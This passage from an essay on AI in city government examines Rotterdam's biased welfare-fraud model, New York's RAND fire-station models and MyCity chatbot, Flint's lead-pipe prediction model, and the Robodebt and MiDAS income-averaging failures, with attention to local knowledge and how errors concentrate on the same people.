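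Few of the inputs had much to do with breaking the rules. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) points out that most describe people's identity or circumstances, and some record good reasons for not working, such as medical exemptions from applying for jobs. It argues that anyone who read the list knowing the history of Dutch welfare policy could have predicted the bias. That is plausible for the language inputs, an obvious proxy for ethnicity, but a list does not show how much each input matters. Being married looks as intrusive as age, yet it had about one percent of age's importance in the model.

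The model learned from the records of 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half of them had some irregularity, compared with around 21 percent of people picked at random. The gap probably arose because the city also chose people by methods such as anonymous tips, themed checks on particular groups and the model's own rankings. Each year Rotterdam built a new model using the results of all these checks.

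This is very close to the road-repair loop, with random checks in place of the street survey. Rotterdam did carry out random checks, but it mixed the results with the rest of its data. It is not known how far the loop distorted the scores, because the city declined to explain in detail how it had selected the people in the data. The data also included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880, yet being young raised a person's score more than anything else.

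### How journalists tested it

Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share the code behind its system. The city also released the list of inputs, its internal evaluations and, when it faced possible court action, the working model. It refused to release the training data and sent charts summarising it instead, but the journalists found the underlying records, without names, in the same file as the charts. Rotterdam said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data. They kept it for their analysis and planned to delete it after publication.

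In one test, the journalists compared groups in the real records, for example by checking what share of parents and of other people scored in the top tenth. But parents may also differ from other people in age or income, so a second test changed chosen facts and held the rest constant. The journalists made two copies of all the records, set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference in the scores then had to come from sex alone.

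| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a high-risk score | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch | Strong Dutch | About 2.2 times | Altered |
| Money troubles | No money troubles | More than twice | Real |
| Parents | Everyone else | A little over twice | Real |
| Mothers with money troubles | Men with the opposite traits | Almost three times | Altered |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than five times | Altered |

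Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. Small effects like this one added up. When all 30,000 recipients were ranked from least to most risky, a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam came 16,815th. Changing his record to that of a woman with two children, a long past relationship and trouble paying her bills moved it to about 28,700th, well inside the riskiest tenth.

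These tests show who got high scores, but not whether those people broke the rules more often. Even a model that worked perfectly would give some groups higher scores if irregularities were more common among them. To check whether they were, the journalists needed the result of each past check, which Rotterdam withheld. They also tested only the version from 2020 and 2021, and some of their altered records described unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child.

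The model's performance in the city's own evaluation is harder to excuse, because it was only 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. If that refers to the share of selected people who had an irregularity, about 31 in every 100 would have had one, compared with 21 in a random draw. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh given those numbers, but more than two-thirds of the people the city called in would still have had no irregularity.

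### What Rotterdam did

The city's independent audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised the system before the journalists published their tests. Its 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie*, found that residents could not see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation to a check. It also warned that using low literacy as a proxy could bias the results. The city's executive accepted all six of the report's recommendations. In 2021 the city removed sex and several language and health inputs but kept age and number of children. It stopped using the model the same year.

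Rotterdam then tried to build a better model but gave up because it could not rule out bias, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* for Amsterdam describes how that city also spent years trying to build an unbiased model.

The city still defends the checks for which the old model selected people. In a letter to councillors, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), it argued that these checks are routine conversations, not fraud investigations. It said that a consultant conducts them in the same way however the city chose the person, and that most irregularities are mistakes to put right. In 2023, after the city had stopped using the model, 89 percent of checks found the benefit lawful, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel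 motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024).

Lighthouse Reports found that some referrals led to home visits, and that small errors had cost people part or all of their benefits. Investigators went through one mother's laundry and counted the toothbrushes in her home, and an official review later upheld her complaint. The model never decided whether anyone kept a benefit, so it was formally at the lowest level of delegation, but it largely determined who was investigated.

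Rotterdam has been more open than other cities, but its disclosures contain errors. The English version of the Algorithm Register entry states that the model did not process age or health. The city's own list of inputs, which van Schie and colleagues reproduce in part, starts with age and includes psychological problems. A later audit, covered in Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, identified more than 60 possibly risky algorithms in the city, while Rotterdam's register listed 20. The city drafted new rules for AI in October 2025, partly in response to the auditors' advice (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

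### Do language models still need categories?

Rotterdam's model could use a caseworker's comment only as a 1 or a 0. A current language model can read the comment and easily tell praise from criticism. It can also read a letter in Arabic, transcribe a phone call or describe a photograph of a broken pavement. A city may therefore no longer need to force people into categories, and if so, much of the case against legibility is out of date.

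Letting residents describe their circumstances in their own words has considerable advantages. A woman who left her job to look after a sick child may find that a form offers her only "employed" and "looking for work", so the office has no record that she is caring for her child. She can explain this to a language model, which can ask about anything she left out. New York's 311 app already does a small version of this when it suggests a complaint type from a photo, so residents don't have to know the city's list.

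AI might also make the government more legible to its residents. Caputo argues that American agencies have long faced a trade-off between using the expertise that complex problems require and keeping their work simple enough for courts and the public to check. Revising one federal air-pollution limit took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and the published explanation ran to 200 pages. An outsider could use a language model to query a record like that, asking which assumptions the conclusion depends on and getting an answer in ordinary language. Caputo would also require agencies to keep a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests and versions, and to go through a new public process when an update amounts to changing a rule.

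This is a proposal for federal agencies, not a report of a trial, and Caputo accepts that it would need testing in each area of use. Rotterdam also shows a limit of the proposal, since a language model cannot find assumptions in documents that a city withholds. The journalists spent most of their two years on the case getting the city to release its files, and it never released the results of individual checks. A file on each year's model would still have saved them a lot of work.

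Another weakness of the broader objection is that reading is only the start of administration. The 311 app accepts any photo, but it has to suggest a type of complaint because a crew needs to know whether to bring asphalt or a chainsaw. Budgets need categories too, because a council cannot set aside money in response to 10,000 letters without knowing how many families need help with rent and roughly how much each should get.

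Appeals may need fixed categories most of all. A woman turned down because her income is over the limit can use her payslips to show that the city made a mistake, but she has nothing definite to dispute if a model read her letter and ranked her need below other people's. Treating similar families alike also requires somebody to decide which differences between them count.

Language models therefore shift the categorising from the resident, who used to do it when she filled in the form, to software that reads what she wrote. That is easier for her, but on a form she could at least see the boxes and complain that none of them fitted. Cities can also now categorise material that was once too expensive to read, such as years of letters and caseworkers' notes, so language models may well make residents more legible than the forms did.

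### What people in Montréal agreed on

Some qualities that matter in a city have no agreed category, such as whether a street feels welcoming. Software that rates such qualities from pictures must first learn from people's judgements, and people may not agree. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, tested how far people agree in Montréal. In one study, 12 people rated 20 streets, seen from 60 viewpoints, for inclusivity, accessibility, appearance and practicality. In another, 28 residents gave interviews and then rated and ranked street images, partly in small groups.

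People agreed more about some qualities visible in a picture than about social ones such as inclusivity. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but did not remove the disagreement. Both groups were small, so the studies are better evidence that people disagree about inclusivity than of how much they disagree.

Mushkani also trained a model on residents' ratings and used it to score about 45,000 street images and map the results across the city. The model accounts for differences between groups of residents, which matters because an average would give the same middling score to a street that everyone finds tolerable and one that half the raters love and half avoid. It can still only use what an image contains, and a daytime photograph is little help in judging how a street feels at night.

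In a larger project, Mushkani worked with 30 community organisations over two years to compare pictures of imagined public spaces made by an AI image generator. They made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of pictures, which Mushkani used to retrain the generator towards what people preferred. Residents then compared the retrained version with the original 2,100 times. They preferred the retrained one 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral the other 1,100 times.

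Of all the judgements, 33 percent favoured the new version and 52 percent were neutral. If the neutral answers are left out, the share favouring the new version rises to 70 percent. Mushkani thinks a city should read so many neutral answers as a sign that the standard is still unsettled, and should not simply train the model harder. That seems sensible, though some of the pairs may just have looked alike. The project set out to keep disagreements visible, but it still had to reduce the communities' 634 concepts to six criteria, because nobody could have compared thousands of images on 634 points.

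## Local knowledge and what automation does to it

Much of what people know about the place where they live never reaches a city's records. A crossing guard knows which drivers never slow down. A clerk knows that an elderly applicant who stops answering letters is probably back in hospital. Local knowledge is this kind of practical knowledge of a particular place, held by residents and front-line staff and often unwritten. Scott calls it mētis, a Greek word for practical cunning, and one of his examples is the harbour pilot. A captain who has crossed an ocean hands over the ship near port because the pilot knows that port's currents and sandbars.

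How much automation threatens this knowledge depends on why nobody has written it down. Sometimes the reason is that nobody has asked. The clerk could type her fact about the hospital into a file in ten seconds, and any colleague could then use it.

Some local knowledge is skill that people cannot put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. They can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. An experienced housing inspector may likewise sense that a building is in trouble before she can say why. This used to be a strong argument against automation, since programmers could not write down a rule that nobody could state. Machine learning has weakened the argument, because software can now learn to recognise faces from examples. But it needs many examples, and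 there are few to learn from when an inspector uses a skill on only three unusual buildings a year.

The hardest knowledge to collect exists only because people act on it. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" makes this argument about prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. Nobody knows the right price beforehand, because it emerges from thousands of people trading on what they know about their own businesses. Most city services have no price, so Hayek's argument applies to them only in part. It does apply when a city auctions the pitches in a street market, because the bids show what each pitch is worth to the traders. If software assigns the pitches instead, nobody bids, and that information never exists for the city to collect.

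### Officials who adapt the rules

The staff who deal with the public hold much of a city's local knowledge. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats, and the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, uses his work to explain what AI may do to their jobs. Lipsky found that junior officials regularly make consequential decisions about how a rule applies to a case. Because no rule anticipates every case, these officials make part of the policy themselves.

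Stephen Goldsmith, a former deputy mayor of New York, writes in Vital City's *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability* that health inspectors fined a restaurant owner in Queens for leaving his mozzarella out of the refrigerator while he was making pizzas. An inspector with some discretion could have given him a warning.

Officials can also use discretion to favour friends, and Lipsky described how those with too many cases take shortcuts, such as serving the easiest cases first or judging people by stereotype. Goldsmith traces New York's rigid rules to reformers reacting to the corruption of Tammany Hall, the political machine that once dominated the city. He thinks they went too far, but the problem was real. Taking decisions away from front-line staff can therefore remove favouritism along with knowledge, and only evidence from particular services can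 show which effect matters more.

### New York's fire models

In 1968, New York City's Fire Department began working with the New York City-RAND Institute, an offshoot of the RAND research organisation. Fire alarms rose from 69,000 in 1956 to 240,000 in 1969, according to a White House memo quoted in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017). The city wanted to know how many fire companies (crews, each with its own engine or ladder truck) it needed and where to put them.

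The analysts measured success by response time. They presumed that quicker arrival would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown", as quoted by Thomson (2012) in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*. One rule they used, from *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances*, was that the average distance to a fire varies inversely with the square root of the number of stations in a region. Going from four stations to three raises the average distance by about 15 percent, while going from 16 to 15 raises it by only about 3 percent. The analysts then converted distance into time. One of their models, described in RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times*, also allowed for how often alarms came in and how long each one kept a company busy.

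Thomson points out that the city had put many companies in some regions because those regions had many fires. Their short response times reflected earlier decisions by people who knew where the danger was. The analysts did compare regions of similar hazard, which should have helped, but they still treated a fast response as a sign that a region had companies to spare. Their reasoning therefore implied that closing a company would do the least harm in a region that already had many.

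In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. In areas with many fires it also began sending fewer companies to alarms that seemed less serious. The RAND team's 1975 article, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, reports savings of over $5 million a year, less work for the crews and a fairer distribution of companies. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, critics of the project, counted 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975, generally from areas with many fires. In 1975 the city also took one firefighter off each engine and ladder crew.

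In 1968 the firefighters' unions forced the city to open 16 new fire companies in poor neighbourhoods, mostly to support crews that could not keep up. Charles Kirby, the division chief in the South Bronx, wrote in 1970 that the Bronx's new companies would absorb much of the expected rise in fires while the city dealt with the causes, including bad housing and poor rubbish collection. He also wanted a senior fire officer to sit on the city's housing agencies. A model of travel times could not take this advice into account.

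Between 1970 and 1981 the Bronx lost around 100,000 homes, about a fifth of its housing, to arson and abandonment. The Wallaces blame the closures, which they think let fire and abandonment spread from building to building like a disease. In *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980) they questioned the RAND team's professional competence. They objected that the team had used calculated travel times instead of actual deaths, injuries and damage, and had checked its formulas only against another model. In *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, the team complained that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations in reply to a paper that barely mentioned New York.

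The historian Bench Ansfield has a different explanation, which Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx* (2026) finds persuasive. Landlords could insure decaying buildings for far more than they were worth, and some hired people to burn the buildings down. One landlord paid $5,000 for a building insured for more than 50 times that amount. Public housing in the same borough hardly burned, though this alone is weak evidence because public housing may have been harder to set alight. Thousands of formerly private homes also escaped after the city took them over for unpaid taxes, which is stronger evidence because nobody could then profit from a fire.

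The Wallaces reply that proven arson was always a small share of fires, though arson is hard to prove. Both explanations can be true, because arson increases the number of fires and closing fire companies lets each fire destroy more. The closures cannot have started the wave of fires, since alarms had more than tripled before 1972, but they may well have made it worse.

Sources also disagree about whether to blame the models or the politicians who used them. Penguin Random House, which publishes Joe Flood's book *The Fires*, attributes the displacement of more than 600,000 people to fire-service cuts based on RAND's models. New Politics' review of the book, *The Fires Next Time*, puts more of the blame on officials who could have stopped the fires and did not. The Wallaces blame both, arguing that officials wanted to clear poor neighbourhoods and that the models made this look scientific.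 RAND wrote only that the changes were "based partially on this analysis".

Politicians decided to save money, and they could have used the same formulas to choose where to add a fire company. But the analysts chose a measure that made busy districts look well supplied, and it stayed in use after they left. Thomson examined six companies that the city closed in 2003 and 20 more that it proposed to close in 2011. Of those 26, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

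### Flint's lead pipes

In 2014 a state-appointed manager switched the water supply of Flint, Michigan, to the Flint River to save money. Without proper treatment, the new water corroded the pipes and picked up lead. Residents complained about its colour and smell, but *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) reports that the complaints "were dismissed as anecdotal". Officials took the problem seriously only after a local doctor noticed rising lead levels in children's blood.

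The city then had to replace the lead pipes that joined homes to the water mains, but nobody knew where they were. A resident could see the part of the pipe that entered the basement, but the rest was under the street. The city found over 100,000 handwritten index cards and some marked-up maps in the basement of the water department, but they were not much help. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared the records with what crews and inspectors found. Of 1,489 homes listed as copper, about a quarter had some other material in at least part of the line.

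Abernethy and colleagues, a team of volunteer computer scientists, built a model to work out where to dig. It used the age, value and location of each home, the old records, and results from residents' water-testing kits. A set of decision trees estimated the chance that each home had a dangerous pipe. A second layer adjusted the estimate by area, relying more on the city-wide pattern where there had been few digs. Crews entered what they found in a phone app, and the team retrained the model on the results. In a test on 1,606 homes left out of its training data, the model was right about 92 percent of the time.

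The early data had the same fault as Rotterdam's welfare records. Crews had dug mostly where they expected lead, so a model trained on those digs would predict too much of it elsewhere. The team persuaded the city to check a more representative set of homes with a hydrovac, a truck that digs a small hole with water and suction for as little as $250. Even so, the team's 2016 estimate of 20,600 to 37,100 replacements was much too high. The final number of dangerous lines was about 13,000.

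At the end of 2017 the city signed a $5 million contract with AECOM, a large engineering firm, to run the programme. AECOM stopped using the model's predictions. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) gives the results.

| Period and area | Homes checked | Dangerous pipes found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city, to the end of 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
| Whole city, 2018 to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
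| Fifth Ward, January to August 2018 | 163 | 156 | 96% |
| Second Ward, January to August 2018 | 1,220 | 46 | 4% |

Dropping the model explains only part of the fall from 70 to 15 percent. The earlier crews had already worked through some of the worst areas, and Abernethy and colleagues admit that the model had less influence on which homes got new pipes than on which homes the hydrovac crews inspected. The two wards are better evidence. The model had predicted a hit rate of about 80 percent in the Fifth Ward, where AECOM's contractors did the least digging. They did no digging in one voting precinct with a predicted rate of 93 percent, but in another with a predicted rate of 14 percent they dug 417 times and found almost nothing. After a lawsuit the city went back to the model in 2019, and the hit rate nearly recovered, according to Webb and colleagues, who include some of the model's builders.

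Webb and colleagues also calculated the cost of a low hit rate. The city paid $5,000 to replace a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found only copper. At a hit rate of *r*, replacing *N* pipes costs 5,000*N* + 3,000*N*(1/*r* − 1) dollars. Replacing 100 pipes costs about $629,000 at a hit rate of 70 percent and $2.2 million at 15 percent.

AECOM dug in the wrong places partly because of politics. City officials did not want to tell a council member why there was no work in their ward. Residents asked why crews had dug at a neighbour's house and not theirs, and the mayor, Karen Weaver, decided that crews should dig at every house on the chosen blocks. She also stopped the use of hydrovacs, after the small holes they dug had missed some lead pipes. AECOM's project manager thought residents who had been through the water crisis would not accept being told to trust a computer model, but at least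 one resident, Arthur Woodson, told the council that the city "should've been using the model" (Water Online, 2019).

Flint eventually checked nearly every address. According to the City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone*, crews had dug at about 31,930 addresses by August 2026 and found only copper pipes at 18,950 of them. *Flint's still-unfinished lead pipe replacement*, from CBS News, reports the criticism that sending crews to the homes most likely to need new pipes kept them from working through a neighbourhood street by street. Newark, New Jersey, went block by block and avoided many of Flint's delays.

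If a city is going to dig up every street anyway, a model can only change the order in which crews dig. The order mattered in Flint, because a family in the Fifth Ward could go on drinking from a lead pipe while crews uncovered copper in the Second. But the demand to check every home was also reasonable. A model that is right 92 percent of the time is wrong for about one home in 12, and officials had already told these residents that their water was safe.

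The evidence on local knowledge is therefore mixed. In New York a model gave too little weight to what fire officers knew, while in Flint a model was a better guide to the pipes than the city's records, its politicians or the firm it hired. One difference is that every hole dug in Flint showed whether the prediction was right, and the team used the result. RAND's analysts could check how fast the engines travelled, but they could not tell from their measure how many people the closures would harm.

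### How knowledge disappears

A city loses local knowledge most directly when the people who have it leave. The best-documented case is the state of Indiana, which replaced face-to-face interviews for food and medical benefits with online forms and a call centre. According to the Roosevelt Institute's account of Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, new call-centre workers were too inexperienced to judge the cases they received and could not keep millions of pages in order. Denials rose by 50 percent. The remaining state caseworkers had to correct the mistakes, and many of them burned out and left too. Indiana's system was much cruder than current AI, but a better system would not by itself bring back the people who knew what to do when it failed.

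Flint lost knowledge in a similar way, but the knowledge was of how to use the model. The first team's contract ended in October 2017 and AECOM's did not begin until the end of December, so the two never worked together. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's builders, offered AECOM a score for every address and sent its project manager five emails but got no reply. The manager told Alexis Madrigal of *The Atlantic*, whose article Route Fifty reprinted, that his company had only a map.

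Cities also lose staff for reasons unrelated to software. At the start of the pandemic, American state and local governments laid off more than 700,000 people and another 150,000 retired early. The number of applicants for government jobs then halved between 2021 and 2022. A short-staffed city may buy AI because its experienced clerks have already left, and a system that can apply the written rules is then better than leaving the job unfilled.

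Staff who stay can lose practice. There are few direct measurements of this in city offices, so the argument rests mainly on how the work changes. Public administrators told researchers that chatbots shorten calls and leave them with the more specialised cases. That saves time, but new clerks learn from the easy cases. Nevada has been developing a system to draft rulings on unemployment appeals, and an official there called it "somewhat of a training tool" because it finds laws the reviewers may not have known about. A reviewer who learns the law from the system will have trouble noticing when the system gets it wrong.

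Workers' reports about AI are mixed. More than half of the senior American government workers in a 2024 survey regularly used it. In another survey, which was not limited to government, over 75 percent of workers said AI had made their job harder or added to their workload. A clerk in San José values AI translation because residents can now follow council meetings in almost 50 languages instead of three. Officials in San Francisco declined to use such tools because they make mistakes. The Roosevelt Institute, which collected these reports, is openly worried about public jobs, and much of its evidence concerns models that have since been surpassed. Staff have fewer mistakes to correct when a model is more accurate, but they also get less practice at correcting them.

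Informal complaints can disappear too, even when the city keeps all its staff. In September 2026 Audrey Tang, who worked on digital participation in Taiwan's government, applied for a New York City identity card and later phoned 311 with a question about it. Tang recounts in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (2026) that the operator was patient and found a Mandarin interpreter, but 311 had no category for the card and could not open a case. The operator could only forward the question as feedback, with a reply due in 14 working days. Somebody at the city knew the answer, but Tang had no way to reach that person. A counter clerk who hears the same odd question five times in a week may mention it to her manager, but the manager will not find it in the 311 figures if it never becomes a case.

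### Using AI to collect what people know

Tang proposes that AI connect each resident with the city worker responsible for the problem, rather than answer in the worker's place. Tang would also have cities use Polis, a tool that Taiwan used when writing rules for ride-sharing. Participants see statements by other people and can agree, disagree or pass, but cannot reply. The statements that attract support from opposing groups go to discussion and then to the regulators.

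In his Vital City article, Goldsmith goes further and argues that AI could give front-line staff more discretion. An inspector entering the pizzeria in Queens would see that the kitchen had a clean record, and could give a warning. The system would record who decided what, so a supervisor could look for patterns across dozens of inspectors, such as fines that depend on the owner's race more than on the violation. This is a good answer to Lipsky's problem because it keeps officials' discretion and checks how they use it, while the usual remedy for biased discretion is to abolish it. Goldsmith also suggests that AI could pick up complaints from social media, where residents may post pictures of shoddy work in a park weeks before the city hears about it.

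Tang and Goldsmith offer proposals, and neither gives measured results from a city that has tried the whole idea. Goldsmith warns that most city data is still in old systems that don't work together, and that managers may watch their staff too closely or approve whatever the software suggests. Close monitoring could also defeat the purpose, because an inspector who knows the system counts every warning may decide that a fine is safer for his career.

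Some parts of the idea have evidence behind them. Flint's model found lead by combining residents' water tests with reports from crews on the street. In Los Angeles, a non-profit has built a chatbot that helps case managers search benefit rules, including a 417-page handbook for one programme, and links to the original text so they can check its answers. The chatbot gives staff the city's written knowledge but doesn't collect theirs. Both projects deal with facts that somebody could write down. It is much less clear that software can learn a skill that staff use only in rare cases. People also produce some knowledge by acting, and software cannot collect that knowledge once they stop.

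Tang's plan also needs staff who can respond to complaints. Software may find the one person who knows why an identity card is late, but that person must have time to answer the phone and the authority to fix the problem. If a city pays for the software by cutting that person's job, it will record complaints well but have nobody who can resolve them.

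## How automated administration fails

Automation fails when it does worse than people would have done in the same service. It may make more mistakes, or its mistakes may do more harm or take longer to correct. A mistake by an AI system does not by itself show that a city should have left the work to people, because every office that handles benefits or permits makes mistakes.

To apply that test, a city has to know how often its own staff get things wrong. One of the few comparisons comes from Michigan, whose unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. When the agency later reviewed the accusations that nobody had appealed, it reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review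 of fraud determination cases* (2017).

The investigators did better than the computer but were still wrong nearly half the time. Their error rate is an imperfect baseline, because the program had picked their cases and the agency had used one of its faulty methods on many of them. Michigan's judges also changed 41 percent of all the agency decisions they heard in the year to September 2016, though people mostly appeal when they think they will win. A city that compares AI with a flawless clerk may therefore reject a system that would do better than its actual clerks.

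### Five kinds of failure

Suppose a city uses AI to decide which families get help with their rent. The service could fail in at least five ways, and the usual test of comparing the system's decisions with past cases would miss most of them.

| Failure | What happens | What the usual test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The system reads an income of $1,900 as $9,100 | An error, if the tester knows the true income |
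| Wrong rule applied correctly | The system reads every payslip correctly but uses an unlawful income limit | Nothing, if the past decisions used the same limit |
| Outage | A network fault stops all payments for a week | Nothing, because testers run the system while it works |
| Attack | A thief changes the bank details on 200 awards | Nothing, unless testers try to break in |
| Bad purpose | The council demands so many documents that eligible families give up, as it intended | Nothing, because every refusal follows the rules |

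A high accuracy score is therefore good evidence only that a system gives few wrong answers, and only if the tester has a reliable record of the right ones. Rotterdam's past investigations did not provide such a record.

### The same thousand people

Errors also differ in how they are spread. Suppose the rent system makes one decision a month for each of the same 100,000 residents and gets 1 percent of the decisions wrong. It makes 1,000 wrong decisions a month, or 12,000 a year.

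If the errors are independent, like a tired clerk's typing mistakes, they mostly fall on different people each month. About 11,400 residents get at least one wrong decision during the year, but only about 620 of them get more than one. If a single faulty rule causes all the errors, the same 1,000 people get a wrong decision every month. If each wrong decision costs a resident $200, most people affected by independent errors lose $200 over the year and may pay a bill late. Each person affected by the faulty rule loses $2,400, and a family that loses that much could lose its home.

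Suppose 5 percent of residents appeal every wrong decision they receive, and the rest never appeal. The city corrects the decision when an appeal succeeds but doesn't look for the cause of the error.

| | Scattered errors | One faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in January | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals in January | About 50 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions in December | 1,000 | 950 |
| Appeals in December | About 50 | 0 |
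| Appeals over the year | About 600 | 50 |

In January the city receives about 50 appeals either way. By December the appeals against the faulty rule have stopped, and a manager could easily conclude that the city had solved the problem, although 950 people are still losing $200 a month. If instead 5 percent of those still affected appeal each month, appeals fall gradually from 50 to 28, and about 540 people are still losing money after a year.

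An appeal rate of 5 percent is not unusually low. In Michigan, people appealed about 7 percent of the fraud findings from this period.

Shared errors do have an advantage, because a single correction can fix them all. The 50 appeals in January would also have the same cause, so anyone who read them together might spot it in an afternoon, though an official who decided them one at a time probably would not. Human offices can share errors too, for example when everyone works from the same bad manual. But some clerks will misread the manual or quietly ignore it, whereas software applies it to everyone.

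### Why New York kept its chatbot

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 The Markup, which investigates technology, and the local newsroom THE CITY tested it with basic questions. The chatbot replied that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that businesses could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The law forbids all three, though landlords can refuse vouchers in rare cases.

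Mayor Eric Adams left the chatbot online and promised to make it the best "on the globe". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the city added a warning not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes. The city later improved some answers and apparently limited the questions the chatbot would take.

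The chatbot was still online when Adams left office. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

The faults were easy to find, since reporters had found them by typing in questions, but correction took a change of government, partly because the people most at risk were not the users. A waiter whose employer kept his tips on the chatbot's advice would have blamed the employer, if he noticed at all. He had no city decision to appeal, so his loss would not have appeared in any count of complaints. The warnings also made users responsible for checking the answers, which the chatbot should have saved them from doing.

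Politics probably also mattered. Adams had presented the chatbot as a sign of the city's leadership in AI, and his chief adviser compared its errors to the early problems of MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time. Adams would have had to admit a mistake to withdraw the chatbot, while Mamdani could blame the mistake on Adams. Mamdani was also looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap. He learned about the chatbot because a member of his transition team had seen the news coverage, so the correction depended more on journalists and a budget crisis than on any monitoring by the city.

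The reporters' tests do not show how often the chatbot was wrong or how many businesses followed its advice. We also have no figure for how often city employees give business owners bad advice. In 2025 the city council passed a law creating an office to evaluate algorithmic tools and handle complaints about them. The office was due by June 2026, but City & State found no sign of it in July.

### Two governments that averaged wages

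Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt did far more damage than MyCity. Neither was a city system, and both applied rules written by people rather than learned from data. They are still relevant to cities, which also check incomes before paying benefits, because a modern AI system can apply a bad rule just as well as an old program can.

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. People on benefits reported their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided a person's annual income evenly among 26 fortnights, compared the average with what the person had reported for each one, and, where the average was higher, treated the difference as income the person had probably hidden.

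Suppose a woman has no work for half the year and claims benefits, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. The software spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She then appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported no income.

This calculation alone would only have cast suspicion on the wrong people. Reversing the burden of proof turned that suspicion into debt. Previously, compliance officers had examined the file and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, the woman had to show that the average was wrong, and if she didn't, the government demanded repayment. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, posted by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, describes people having to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, though nobody had told them they would need to. Someone who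 had moved house or thrown away her payslips could owe money because she couldn't answer.

*Accountability and justice*, which called for a royal commission, estimates that the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. By then the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

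Michigan made the same mistake with quarters instead of years. Its MiDAS system decided fraud cases without human checks from October 2013 to August 2015. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks, so people appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. This error caused 72 percent of the reversals in staff-handled cases reviewed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In its review, the agency dropped these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often did not.

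People accused by MiDAS also had trouble defending themselves. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not notified them properly, so they could not appeal in time. Northern Express describes a part-time worker named Martin who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. It took her a year and a half to win, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

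In most of the 85 percent of cases that were reversed, the agency concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. A higher figure of 93 percent is still cited, including by the agency's director in a letter about the $78 million replacement for MiDAS (Dale, 2023). That figure comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, less than half the total (Associated Press, 2017).

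Robodebt continued despite warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, pilot results implied that 60 percent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, and front-line staff objected. But managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so a wrong debt counted in the scheme's favour if somebody paid it. In this respect Robodebt resembled a system that works as designed for a bad purpose, although recovering genuine overpayments was a legitimate aim.

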